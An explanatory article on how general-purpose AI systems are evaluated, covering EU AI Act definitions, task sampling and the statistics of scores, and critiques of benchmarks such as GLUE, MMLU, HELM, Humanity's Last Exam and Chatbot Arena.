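# Evaluating general-purpose AI systems sold for many tasks

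## Why a system sold for any task is hard to test

A general-purpose AI system is one that a company offers for an open-ended range of tasks rather than one intended use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Each combines a large language model, which is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text by predicting the next word, with an interface and usually tools such as web search. Customers use the same product to write software, draft letters, summarise contracts and ask about their health.

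Evaluation means measuring how an AI system behaves so that people can decide whether to use it, and for what. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists marketing material, procurement guidelines and public policy among the places where test scores now inform decisions. Most people who read the scores there want to know how well the system will do the work they have in mind.

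### One intended use, or none in particular

Someone testing a product that only transcribes speech knows what to check. They can record people with the accents and background noise that customers will have, run the recordings through the product, and count the wrong words. Testers might disagree about which accents to include, but not about what the product is for.

Much of the vocabulary of the EU's AI Act suits a product sold for one task, such as transcription. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, the sales and promotional material and the technical documentation. It defines "performance" as the system's ability to achieve that purpose, so a tester can measure how well a transcription product transcribes speech. These definitions give the tester very little guidance when a system's advertising invites customers to bring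 any work at all, because no particular result would count as achieving the purpose.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers of generative AI leave its uses open on purpose, which makes it hard to say precisely what a tester should measure. They acknowledge that people have always used other products in unintended ways too. Doctors prescribe medicines off-label, for example, and people do things with personal computers that no manufacturer planned. But a drug regulator can treat off-label use as a departure from the uses covered in trials, and can collect reports of side effects afterwards, while a general-purpose system has no defined set of intended uses to compare against.

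Narrow systems are not easy to test either. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks how to judge a chess computer that could beat the world champion but lose to an amateur. Chess has far more possible games than anyone could test, and an average over games can hide a cluster of bad ones. But the tester at least knows that the computer will be used to play chess.

### What counts as a wide range of tasks

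Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. A general-purpose AI system runs on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The model definition doesn't specify what makes two tasks distinct, how many tasks make a wide range, or how well a model must perform them to count as competent.

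*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023), written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, compares four criteria for deciding whether a system is general purpose: how many tasks it can do, how well it does them, how easily it adapts to new ones, and whether new abilities emerge as developers scale it up. Counting tasks requires an official list, which the EU did not have. It also requires a standard of quality, because a rudimentary autocomplete program could in theory finish any report, only badly. Emergence is hard to test because even a system's developers may discover some of its abilities only when someone types in the right kind of request.

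The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training computation as a stand-in for generality. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft set the threshold ten times lower, and that models for narrow jobs such as speech transcription are excluded even if they exceed it. A smaller model can still qualify if it can do a wide enough range of tasks, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The threshold is useful to regulators because they can apply it without testing the model on any task, but for the same reason a buyer can't use it to learn which tasks the model does well.

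Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), outside experts working for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, made a more direct attempt in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They began with a list of 14 cognitive abilities, kept four (roughly, attention, language, abstraction and reasoning) and scored 15 models on each. They acknowledge that a different selection would be defensible. The number of models that qualify also depends heavily on the cut-off. Eight of the 15 have an average score above 3.5 on their scale, four are above 4.0 and one is above 4.5. GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, averaged 3.90 and so misses the 4.0 mark, although Burden and colleagues name it as a model that people would intuitively call general-purpose. The difficulty does not depend on the models' age, though newer ones have long since replaced all 15. As they concede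 in a footnote, what counts as a task and what counts as a wide range depend on each other, so an evaluator can reach the same verdict with a few broad domains or with many specific problem types.

### Tasks, items and the list they come from

A task is a kind of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a lease or reconciling accounts. An item is one concrete question or assignment in a test, such as drafting a lease for a particular flat between two named people. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, with a scoring rule, that testers use to compare systems. A benchmark's sampling frame is the list or other source from which its designers draw tasks, and its coverage is the share of the tasks in that frame that it tests.

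Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to handle. A high score on a benchmark that reuses AIME questions is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers, even though the benchmark may look like a test of mathematics in general. Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives an example from office work in *How Do You Measure AI?* (Communications of the ACM). A model can write a cold email that reads like a good one, but this does not show whether the email got a reply.

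O*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks that is sponsored by the US Department of Labor, is the closest thing to a ready-made sampling frame for work. It has data on 923 occupations. The current release of its *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks, each tied to one occupation, and marks as "core" those that score high enough on both relevance and importance.

O*NET's database of American occupations provides a good list of tasks, but the list is awkward to use as a basis for testing. Uuk and colleagues observe that "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them appear as separate tasks, so a tester who counts entries will count some work twice. The list also changes between releases, and the release notes for version 31.0 record new or revised "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations. Because the database covers only occupations, it leaves out what people do with an AI system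 outside paid work, such as planning a holiday or understanding a diagnosis.

Most benchmarks are not built by sampling from a defined set of tasks. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests in real operation, tests on a sample of realistic tasks, and tests on tasks designed for the purpose. They warn that a benchmark result depends on the particular mix of items that produced it. Bean and colleagues, with 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 12.3% simply used whatever dataset was available. A score from a benchmark built without such sampling may be accurate for its own items, but there is no sound way to generalize it to a wider body of work.

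### Two unknowns in one score

Suppose a tester did have a complete list of n tasks. The overall performance of a system would then be a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the system's success rate on a task, and w is that task's weight in the overall score. The weights add up to 1. Testing can measure the success rates, but the list of tasks and their weights must come from elsewhere, and for a system sold for any task both are unknown.

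The weights given to different kinds of tasks can alone reverse a ranking. If System A succeeds on 90% of coding items and 50% of office items, and System B succeeds on 70% of both, then A ranks higher when coding makes up more than half of the total score, and B ranks higher when it makes up less.

| | Coding | Office work | Score if coding is 80% of the work | Score if office work is 80% of the work |
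|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 50 | 82 | 58 |
| System B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Given the same test results, a software firm should buy system A and an accountancy practice should buy system B. The two systems break even for a buyer whose work is half coding, and A is ahead for any buyer who does more coding than that. Further testing of either system would not settle which is better overall, because the answer depends on the buyer's mix of work.

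A benchmark with no explicit weights still weights each kind of task by its number of items. If it has 800 coding items and 200 office items and is scored as a plain percentage, coding gets a weight of 0.8, even if nobody intended that. O*NET rates tasks for importance, relevance and frequency, but those ratings may be the wrong weights for an AI system because they describe jobs as people do them. A bookkeeper who reconciles accounts every day may use an AI system only for letters, and may care most about a rare task where a mistake is expensive.

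### The price of precision

Testers can at least measure success rates, but precise measurement takes many test items. If a system's true success rate on a task is p and the tester tries n independent items, the standard error of the measured rate (its typical distance from the true one) is √(p(1−p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many items. At a true success rate of 50%, five items give a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and a hundred items give 5 points.

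If two systems are each tested on their own 100 items, and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between them is about 7 points, so a real gap of 10 points could easily go undetected. Yet even 100 items for each of the 18,838 tasks in O*NET comes to about 1.9 million items. If an expert needed ten minutes to grade each answer, the grading would take one person more than 150 years of full-time work. For comparison, Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad academic test collection, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

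The figure of 1.9 million applies to measuring the success rate on every task. A tester who wants only the overall score can draw 100 tasks at random, in proportion to their weights, and try one item from each. The standard error is about 5 percentage points however long the list is. Opinion polls work on the same principle. But this method requires the list and the weights, which the tester lacks. It also yields only an average, while a customer who drafts leases wants to know how well the system drafts leases.

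Adding more items to a few tasks does not make up for testing too few tasks. If success rates across tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, as System A's do, the average over 25 randomly drawn tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, even with unlimited items for each task. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often cannot tell whether a lead in a published ranking is real or due to chance.

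Burden thinks testing is harder than any list of tasks suggests, because users combine tasks freely. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. If each way requests can vary is a separate dimension, the number of test items needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten settings along each, three dimensions make a thousand combinations and six make a million. The number of items needed grows this fast only if success on one task doesn't help predict success on similar tasks. Where a system's results on related tasks are correlated, a tester can use far fewer items, but how strongly they are correlated is an empirical question.

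### Wording, tools, users and updates

The arithmetic so far assumes that a request has one wording and that the system is fixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which scores shifted drastically when testers paraphrased a question or changed the names in an arithmetic problem. People who set exams for humans seldom worry about this, but testing a language model with one wording per item leaves part of the uncertainty unmeasured. Even the same wording can produce different answers on different runs.

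Test results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it files, tools and instructions. Burden and colleagues point out that a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic and that web search opens up tasks a model could not otherwise do. They want evaluators to specify these components in advance and keep them the same for every model. This makes comparisons between models fair, but the scores may not hold for a customer whose employer has connected the model to different files and tools.

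They also recommend testing without human intervention, so that the results do not depend on who is helping the system. But such a test leaves out the user, who in ordinary use may notice an error and ask again, or may miss it. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count in which, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took the interaction between people and systems into account.

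Finally, developers keep changing the model. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, advise that every six months the EU revise its method for assessing the most capable models. A companion study, *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, suggests checking whether a modified model still behaves like the old one either by comparing the two versions' abilities or answers directly or by falling back on proxies such as the computation and data that went into the change. Direct comparison means rerunning much of the test.

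These factors multiply, so three wordings, two harnesses, two kinds of user and two model versions a year turn 1.9 million items into about 45 million. A sensible tester would run only a sample of these combinations. But every condition the tester holds fixed is another way a customer's situation may differ from the test.

### Generality instead of intelligence

One alternative to sampling tasks is to test for general intelligence, which a well-chosen puzzle might reveal. The theory is that a system with general intelligence would also do well on practical work, such as handling leases and ledgers. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue against this approach in *On the Measure of a Model* and propose measuring generality instead, meaning how broadly and reliably a system performs across many tasks.

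One paper separates three assumptions that are mixed together in talk of machine intelligence. "Generality" is the aim of building systems that do many things. "Stability" is the belief that some fixed set of tasks will go on representing what matters. "Realism" is the belief that one underlying property explains success across tasks. The paper argues that evaluation needs only the aim of generality. As evidence, it points out that the models that lead on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often presented as a test of intelligence, are not reliably the ones people prefer in side-by-side comparisons. It also offers a thought experiment in which three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second decides that handball and badminton are the sports that count, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to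 build in a general "athletic intelligence" but finds that the games are too different for any single quality to serve all three.

The practical core of this argument seems right. People can check how many named tasks a system can do, while "intelligence" has no agreed definition. But the argument is weaker than it looks in several places.

Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, Q, but they never specify Q. This is the weighted sum again, with Q supplying both the list of tasks and their weights. The gap is easy to miss in the robot story because the successful engineer knows from the start which three sports there are, while a company that sells a system for any task has no such list.

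They also offer a second measure of generality, which is hard to reconcile with the first. They argue that an average cannot distinguish a system that fails only on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest, so they plot success against difficulty and define generality as one divided by the spread of that curve. If one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, and another does the same up to difficulty 10, the weaker system is about 30 times more general by their formula. The measure captures how tidily success falls off as tasks get harder, which is useful to know, but buyers would also need a measure of ability to choose a product.

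Further support comes from a proof that testing on many tasks reduces the error much faster than testing on one. However, the final formula drops a term for the differences between tasks that appears in an earlier step. That term shrinks only when the tester adds tasks, so the formula overstates how much extra items on the same tasks can reduce the error.

The contrast with intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. Dhar and colleagues quote Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which already defines it in terms of breadth. They are really arguing against realism, and they claim that a hidden ability adds nothing to what testers can observe.

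Kearns's results are evidence against such a strong claim. Using scores from a public leaderboard of open models, Kearns estimated a small number of underlying capabilities for each model, accounting for model size and measurement error. These estimates predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than an existing method did. The existing method also extracts hidden capabilities, so the comparison did not directly test whether using them is better than not using them. But if a capability estimated from some tests helps to predict scores on others, it is useful in a way that a simple average of the original scores cannot be. Kearns's findings don't support the idea of a single general intelligence either. In the standard statistical models from psychology, one dominant factor did emerge, but it appeared to be mostly a proxy for model size.

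A claim that a system is general becomes useful to a buyer once the seller says which tasks it covers and in what proportions. To be useful, a claim about underlying ability must predict success on tasks that were not in the test.

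## Academic test collections such as MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM

Researchers were testing language models on a broad range of tasks years before companies sold chatbots to the public, usually by combining many tests into one collection and publishing an overall score. The collections differ mainly in how their designers chose the tests. GLUE combines existing language tasks, MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects, BIG-bench consists of tasks that researchers volunteered, and HELM sets out a grid of uses and measurements and marks the parts it does not cover.

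### Nine language tasks and 57 exam subjects

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* from nine English tasks for which other researchers had already published datasets, reasoning that the field had implicitly agreed that these datasets were challenging and interesting. In every task, the system classifies or rates a sentence or a pair of sentences. In one it must decide whether a film review is positive, and in another whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Several tasks require it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A pair from GLUE's extra diagnostic set consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird" and "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". The first sentence implies the second, but the second does not imply the first, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds only in flight.

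A system's GLUE score is the plain average of its nine task scores, however many items each task has. The Quora test set has about 391,000 pairs, while the smallest test set, on what pronouns refer to, has 146 items. One pronoun item therefore counts for roughly 2,700 times as much as one Quora pair. None of the first systems did better on the pronoun task than always giving the most common answer, so a ninth of the score did not distinguish between them. The best overall score in the original paper was 70.0.

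*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test whose breadth is based on the subjects people study. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. In one mathematics question, the model has to work out how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps (the answer is 40).

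The tester shows the model up to five solved examples from the same subject, then the new question, and counts whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on average. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model in the first round, averaged 43.9%, ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Some subjects have only 100 test questions, so a subject score can have a standard error of up to 5 points, and the 26% in chemistry is indistinguishable from guessing.

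MMLU covers a much wider range of material than GLUE, but only material that examiners test with multiple-choice questions. One of its legal questions is whether a trespassing encyclopedia salesman can claim damages for his injuries, but no task requires the model to write a letter to the salesman's lawyer.

### An open call and a grid

BIG-bench (2022) collected tasks through an open call to other researchers. An open call brings in ideas that no single team would have had. But the tasks depend on what interests the people who respond, so several may be similar, and work that no contributor knows about is missing.

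Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, first described what they wanted to test, then looked for datasets. A scenario in their collection, HELM, combines a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English. They took their tasks from the topics of a large conference on language processing, keeping those that ordinary users would meet directly: question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and a mixed group of text classification tasks. One item in the mixed group is a bank customer's question about why online purchases keep failing, which the model must assign to one of 77 categories.

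HELM has 16 core scenarios, and Liang and colleagues wanted to measure seven things in each: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to disturbances such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They made 98 of these 112 measurements. Eight of the missing ones are bias and toxicity for four multiple-choice scenarios, including MMLU, in which the model writes no text of its own. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness for two sets of news summaries. Liang and colleagues doubted, for instance, that changing the wording of a long article would give a valid measure of robustness or fairness.

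HELM tested 30 models under the same conditions. Developers had previously picked their own tests, so the average model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. HELM raised this to 96.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, but it scored 40.8% on sorting papers for a systematic review, a task on which several other models reached 97.5%. Identical conditions did not always make the comparison fair. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% on a test of common sense when each possible answer appeared in a separate prompt, but 30.2% when all the options appeared together, as in a multiple-choice exam.

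Liang and colleagues declined to reduce HELM's grid of scores to one number, because they thought no single way of combining the results could suit everyone. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes how HELM still ranks models by mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the 16 core scenarios. Nine of the 16 scenarios test question answering, so that one task carries 56% of the weight in the ranking. The win rate also ignores the size of each win and can change when someone adds a new model to the comparison.

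### The museum of everything

A year before HELM, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability. They begin with a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. After seeing several rooms of exhibits, including one for carrots, he opens the last door, labelled "Everything Else", and finds himself outside.

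Raji and colleagues apply the story to GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE, and to ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. They argue that designers of a real test of general ability would choose its tasks systematically, or from a theory of that ability. GLUE's designers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. ImageNet's designers took their categories from a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. The resulting categories include individual dog breeds and "New Zealand beach".

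The next part of the argument is that every dataset comes from particular people and places, and that calling it general hides this. GLUE tests only English. About 45% of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. A collection built from Hindi searches would have very different pictures of weddings, and even of spices.

Raji and colleagues also object to how people use the scores. They argue that researchers compete for small gains on a benchmark and forget the underlying problem, and that an average score doesn't show how serious the errors are. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Companies also use the scores in advertising. In January 2021 Microsoft described its model's above-human result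 on SuperGLUE as "an important milestone toward general AI".

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" concludes that no dataset, however large, can represent general ability. It recommends benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, along with audits, error analysis and test sets that probe particular weaknesses.

The criticisms of how GLUE's tasks were selected and labelled as general seem right, but the further claim that no dataset can measure general ability is less well supported. Raji and colleagues stress that benchmarks are finite, but so are opinion polls, which sample from a known population. They show that GLUE and ImageNet had no such population, but not that defining one is impossible. Results on some tasks may also predict results on others, which is the premise of ADeLe, a method for estimating success on new tasks from measured abilities.

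In HELM, Liang and colleagues address much of the complaint that designers present arbitrary choices as neutral ones. They explain how they chose their tasks, list what is missing and admit that they test only English. Readers can also see from HELM's grid that it has no fairness results for summarisation, whereas they couldn't learn about gaps like this from a GLUE score.

The reply is weaker on generality itself. The 98 filled cells are 87.5% of a grid that Liang and colleagues had already cut down to 16 scenarios, so the figure does not measure how much of people's use of language models HELM covers. Their list of tasks reflects what researchers had studied, and none of the core scenarios involves writing a program or drafting a letter. They acknowledge that customers were already using language models for other things, and that nobody can list all the uses in advance because new technology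 makes people think of new ones. They left dialogue for later work, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the month HELM was published.

### How common the faults are

Raji and colleagues examined a few famous benchmarks. Bean and colleagues show how far similar problems extend. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences, and selected the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts included the word "benchmark" and mentioned language models. They used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to discard articles that did not test what language models can do. This left 522, of which their reviewers kept 445. On a hand-labelled sample of 50 articles, the automatic step had an F1 score of 84%. This score falls both when a filter drops relevant articles and when it keeps irrelevant ones, so the review probably missed some benchmarks.

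For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what its designers wanted to measure, which task they used, how they scored it and what they claimed from the results. For GSM8K, the designers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task was to solve a set of school word problems, and an answer scored only if it exactly matched the right one.

| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
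|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". The figure for validity is based on a lenient count, which includes designers who only suggested that their test captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Exact matching works for answers such as a sum or a date, but not for a lease, because two good leases for the same flat will be worded differently. Its heavy use may help to explain why so few benchmarks contain complete real-world tasks.

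These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer recoded 46 of the papers, average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The percentages still support the charge that designers often pick tasks for convenience and don't defend the choice, but not the stronger claim that representative testing is impossible. Some designers did sample their items at random, though usually to test something much narrower than general ability.

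### How MMLU wore out

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Hendrycks and colleagues report that leading models exceeded human performance on GLUE within a year of its release, and on SuperGLUE about as quickly. They expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

| | MMLU score |
|---|---|
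| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Crowd workers without specialist training, 2020 | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained further on question answering, 2020 | 48.9% |
| Estimated expert level, 2020 | 89.8% |
| Leading models, January 2025 | over 90% |

The expert figure is an estimate of how the top 5% of candidates in each subject would do, with educated guesses where Hendrycks and colleagues had no exam data. The last row comes from *Humanity's Last Exam*, where Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave it as their reason for making a harder test. By mid-2026, top models also scored high on MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU with about 12,000 harder questions, reaching about 91% according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

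MMLU saturated despite having many questions. With 14,079 test questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of only about 0.25 points, so a one-point gap between two models is probably not due to chance. But a model with that score still gets about 1,400 questions wrong, of which one point represents about 140, and it matters why the model gets them wrong.

Errors in the answer key may keep a model from scoring 100%. If 5% of a test's official answers were wrong, a model that knew every right answer would score only about 95%. A model could score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes, by luck or because it had seen the key. Such errors matter little when the best model scores 44%, but become important when the leading models are within a few points of 100%.

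Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data, raises scores without improving ability. MMLU was at risk from the start because its questions came from public websites, and developers train models on text from the web. Liang and colleagues reported only a limited understanding of how contaminated the 30 models they tested were. Contamination can also be deliberate. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes experiments with "cheating" models trained directly on the public test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM that includes MMLU.

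The usual defence is to keep the answers secret. GLUE did this for four of its nine tasks, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, now bases 60% of its Intelligence Index on private test sets or held-out answers. But outsiders can't check a private test for faulty answer keys or judge whether its items resemble their own work.

### Humanity's Last Exam and after

Phan and colleagues intended Humanity's Last Exam to be the final broad academic test with fixed answers. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts who competed for $500,000 in prizes. About a quarter are multiple-choice and the rest need a short exact answer. One question about hummingbirds asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near the tail supports.

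The organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and normally rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and expert reviewers chose the final set from those. The first published scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly a product of this filter. The exam consists of expert questions that the models of the time got wrong, rather than a general sample, so GPT-4o's score of 2.7% is little indication of how much academic knowledge it had. The filter made the exam useful for tracking later progress, but a poor measure of how well a model would do on the questions an expert normally meets.

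*Humanity's Last Exam* described it as plausible that models would pass 50% on the test by the end of 2025. The top score on the public leaderboard was about 38% when *Watson & Holmes* (2026) cited it in February, so the forecast was slightly early by that measure. By May 2026, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7%, Meta's Muse Spark at 58.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2%. Scores on different leaderboards are only roughly comparable, because testers may give models different tools.

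The exam has needed revision as scores have risen. According to an April 2025 notice on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the organisers removed errors the public had reported and questions that a web search could easily answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected version meant for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the level above which faults in the test obscure further progress. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis switched to a refined set of 1,000 questions, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the original exam under "Legacy Evaluations", together with MMLU-Pro.

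Easy questions can also separate strong models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which looks like saturation. Their average fell to 85.8% when models got credit only for succeeding every time, on repeated attempts and on close variants of the same prompt. The stricter figure is more useful to a customer who wants to hand over routine work without checking it.

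Academic questions now play a smaller part in broad rankings. The October 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a "general" category. The refined Humanity's Last Exam counts for 10% and a test of factual knowledge for 15%. Much of the rest consists of longer assignments, such as making changes to software that its maintainers would accept. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with a score of 58, so the index still had room to separate better models. The index's weights are public, whereas readers had to count the tasks in GLUE and HELM to work out theirs. However, weighting the four categories equally is unlikely to match any particular customer's work.

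## Chatbot Arena and ShellBench, where users supply the tasks

Liang and colleagues conceded that nobody could list every use of a language model in advance. An evaluator can instead collect requests from people who already use these systems. Those requests become the sampling frame, and if the evaluator keeps all of them, common kinds of work count for more than rare ones.

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, has collected tasks from its users since 2023. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Because each vote only compares two answers, there is no answer key to leak and no maximum score for the best models to reach. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models.

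### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena's operators therefore fit a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank players in sports and online games. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

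The operators choose the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, the probability that A wins is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A model with a 50-point lead would win about 57% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead would win about 91%.

The method can rank two models that were never compared directly by using their results against common opponents. Singh and colleagues explain that this works only if a chain of comparisons links every model to every other, the comparisons are an unbiased sample, and preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

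Like any overall score, the rating also depends on the mix of requests. If voters prefer model A for coding and model B for office work, the two could swap places if the site drew users with a different mix of tasks.

### Who votes and what sways them

In 2024, the Arena's founders reported that about 77% of conversations were in English and that they expected hobbyists and researchers to make up most of the user base. The requests covered a wide range of subjects. When the founders sorted a sample by topic into 600 clusters, the largest held only about 1% of it. But there is little reason to think that this mix matches the work of an accountancy practice or a hospital.

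Voters also judge an answer right after reading it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a lease can tell whether it is clear and complete, but not whether it would hold up in a dispute two years later.

This leaves room for style to influence the vote. In August 2024 the operators estimated its effect by adding four features of each answer to the rating formula: its length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. In simplified form:

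log-odds that A wins = rating gap + (style weight × difference in style)

Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. These models are now obsolete, but the operators kept the method and made the adjusted ranking the default in 2025. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more of what the user needs, and the formula cannot fully separate that from padding.

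### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed criticism of how the operators ran the Arena. Several of its researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the site. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than competitors' models. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

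Singh and colleagues found that some providers could test several unnamed variants of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the variant's true performance.

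The size of the advantage is less clear. In one passage, simulated testing of 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another, testing 20 variants adds about 50. In a live experiment, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. But each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, and a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of comparisons. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may have been a real difference in quality.

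If those margins are 95% intervals, luck alone would raise the top score among 27 identical variants by a little over 20 points. Any larger gain would have to come from variants that Arena voters actually preferred.

The paper also found large differences in access to data. Providers can keep the requests their models answer and learn from them. By the paper's estimates, OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company.

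Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helped by training models on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited, which suggests that the models mostly learned what Arena users ask and like. An automatic judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human votes.

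The operators had also stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters. They did not announce this, and they officially listed only 47 models as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on older requests and opponents, so it is hard to compare with newer models.

LMArena disputed much of this. It said that some figures were wrong, that it invited every provider to submit more models, and that it published a score only for the model a provider released. The last point is a partial answer. Fresh votes after release would remove the part of a score due to luck, but the provider would still have chosen the variant that suited Arena visitors best.

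The operators had promised stricter rules earlier in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and that differed from the one the public could download. In response to the paper, they said they would also change how they select models for comparison. They did not accept its central recommendation to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants.

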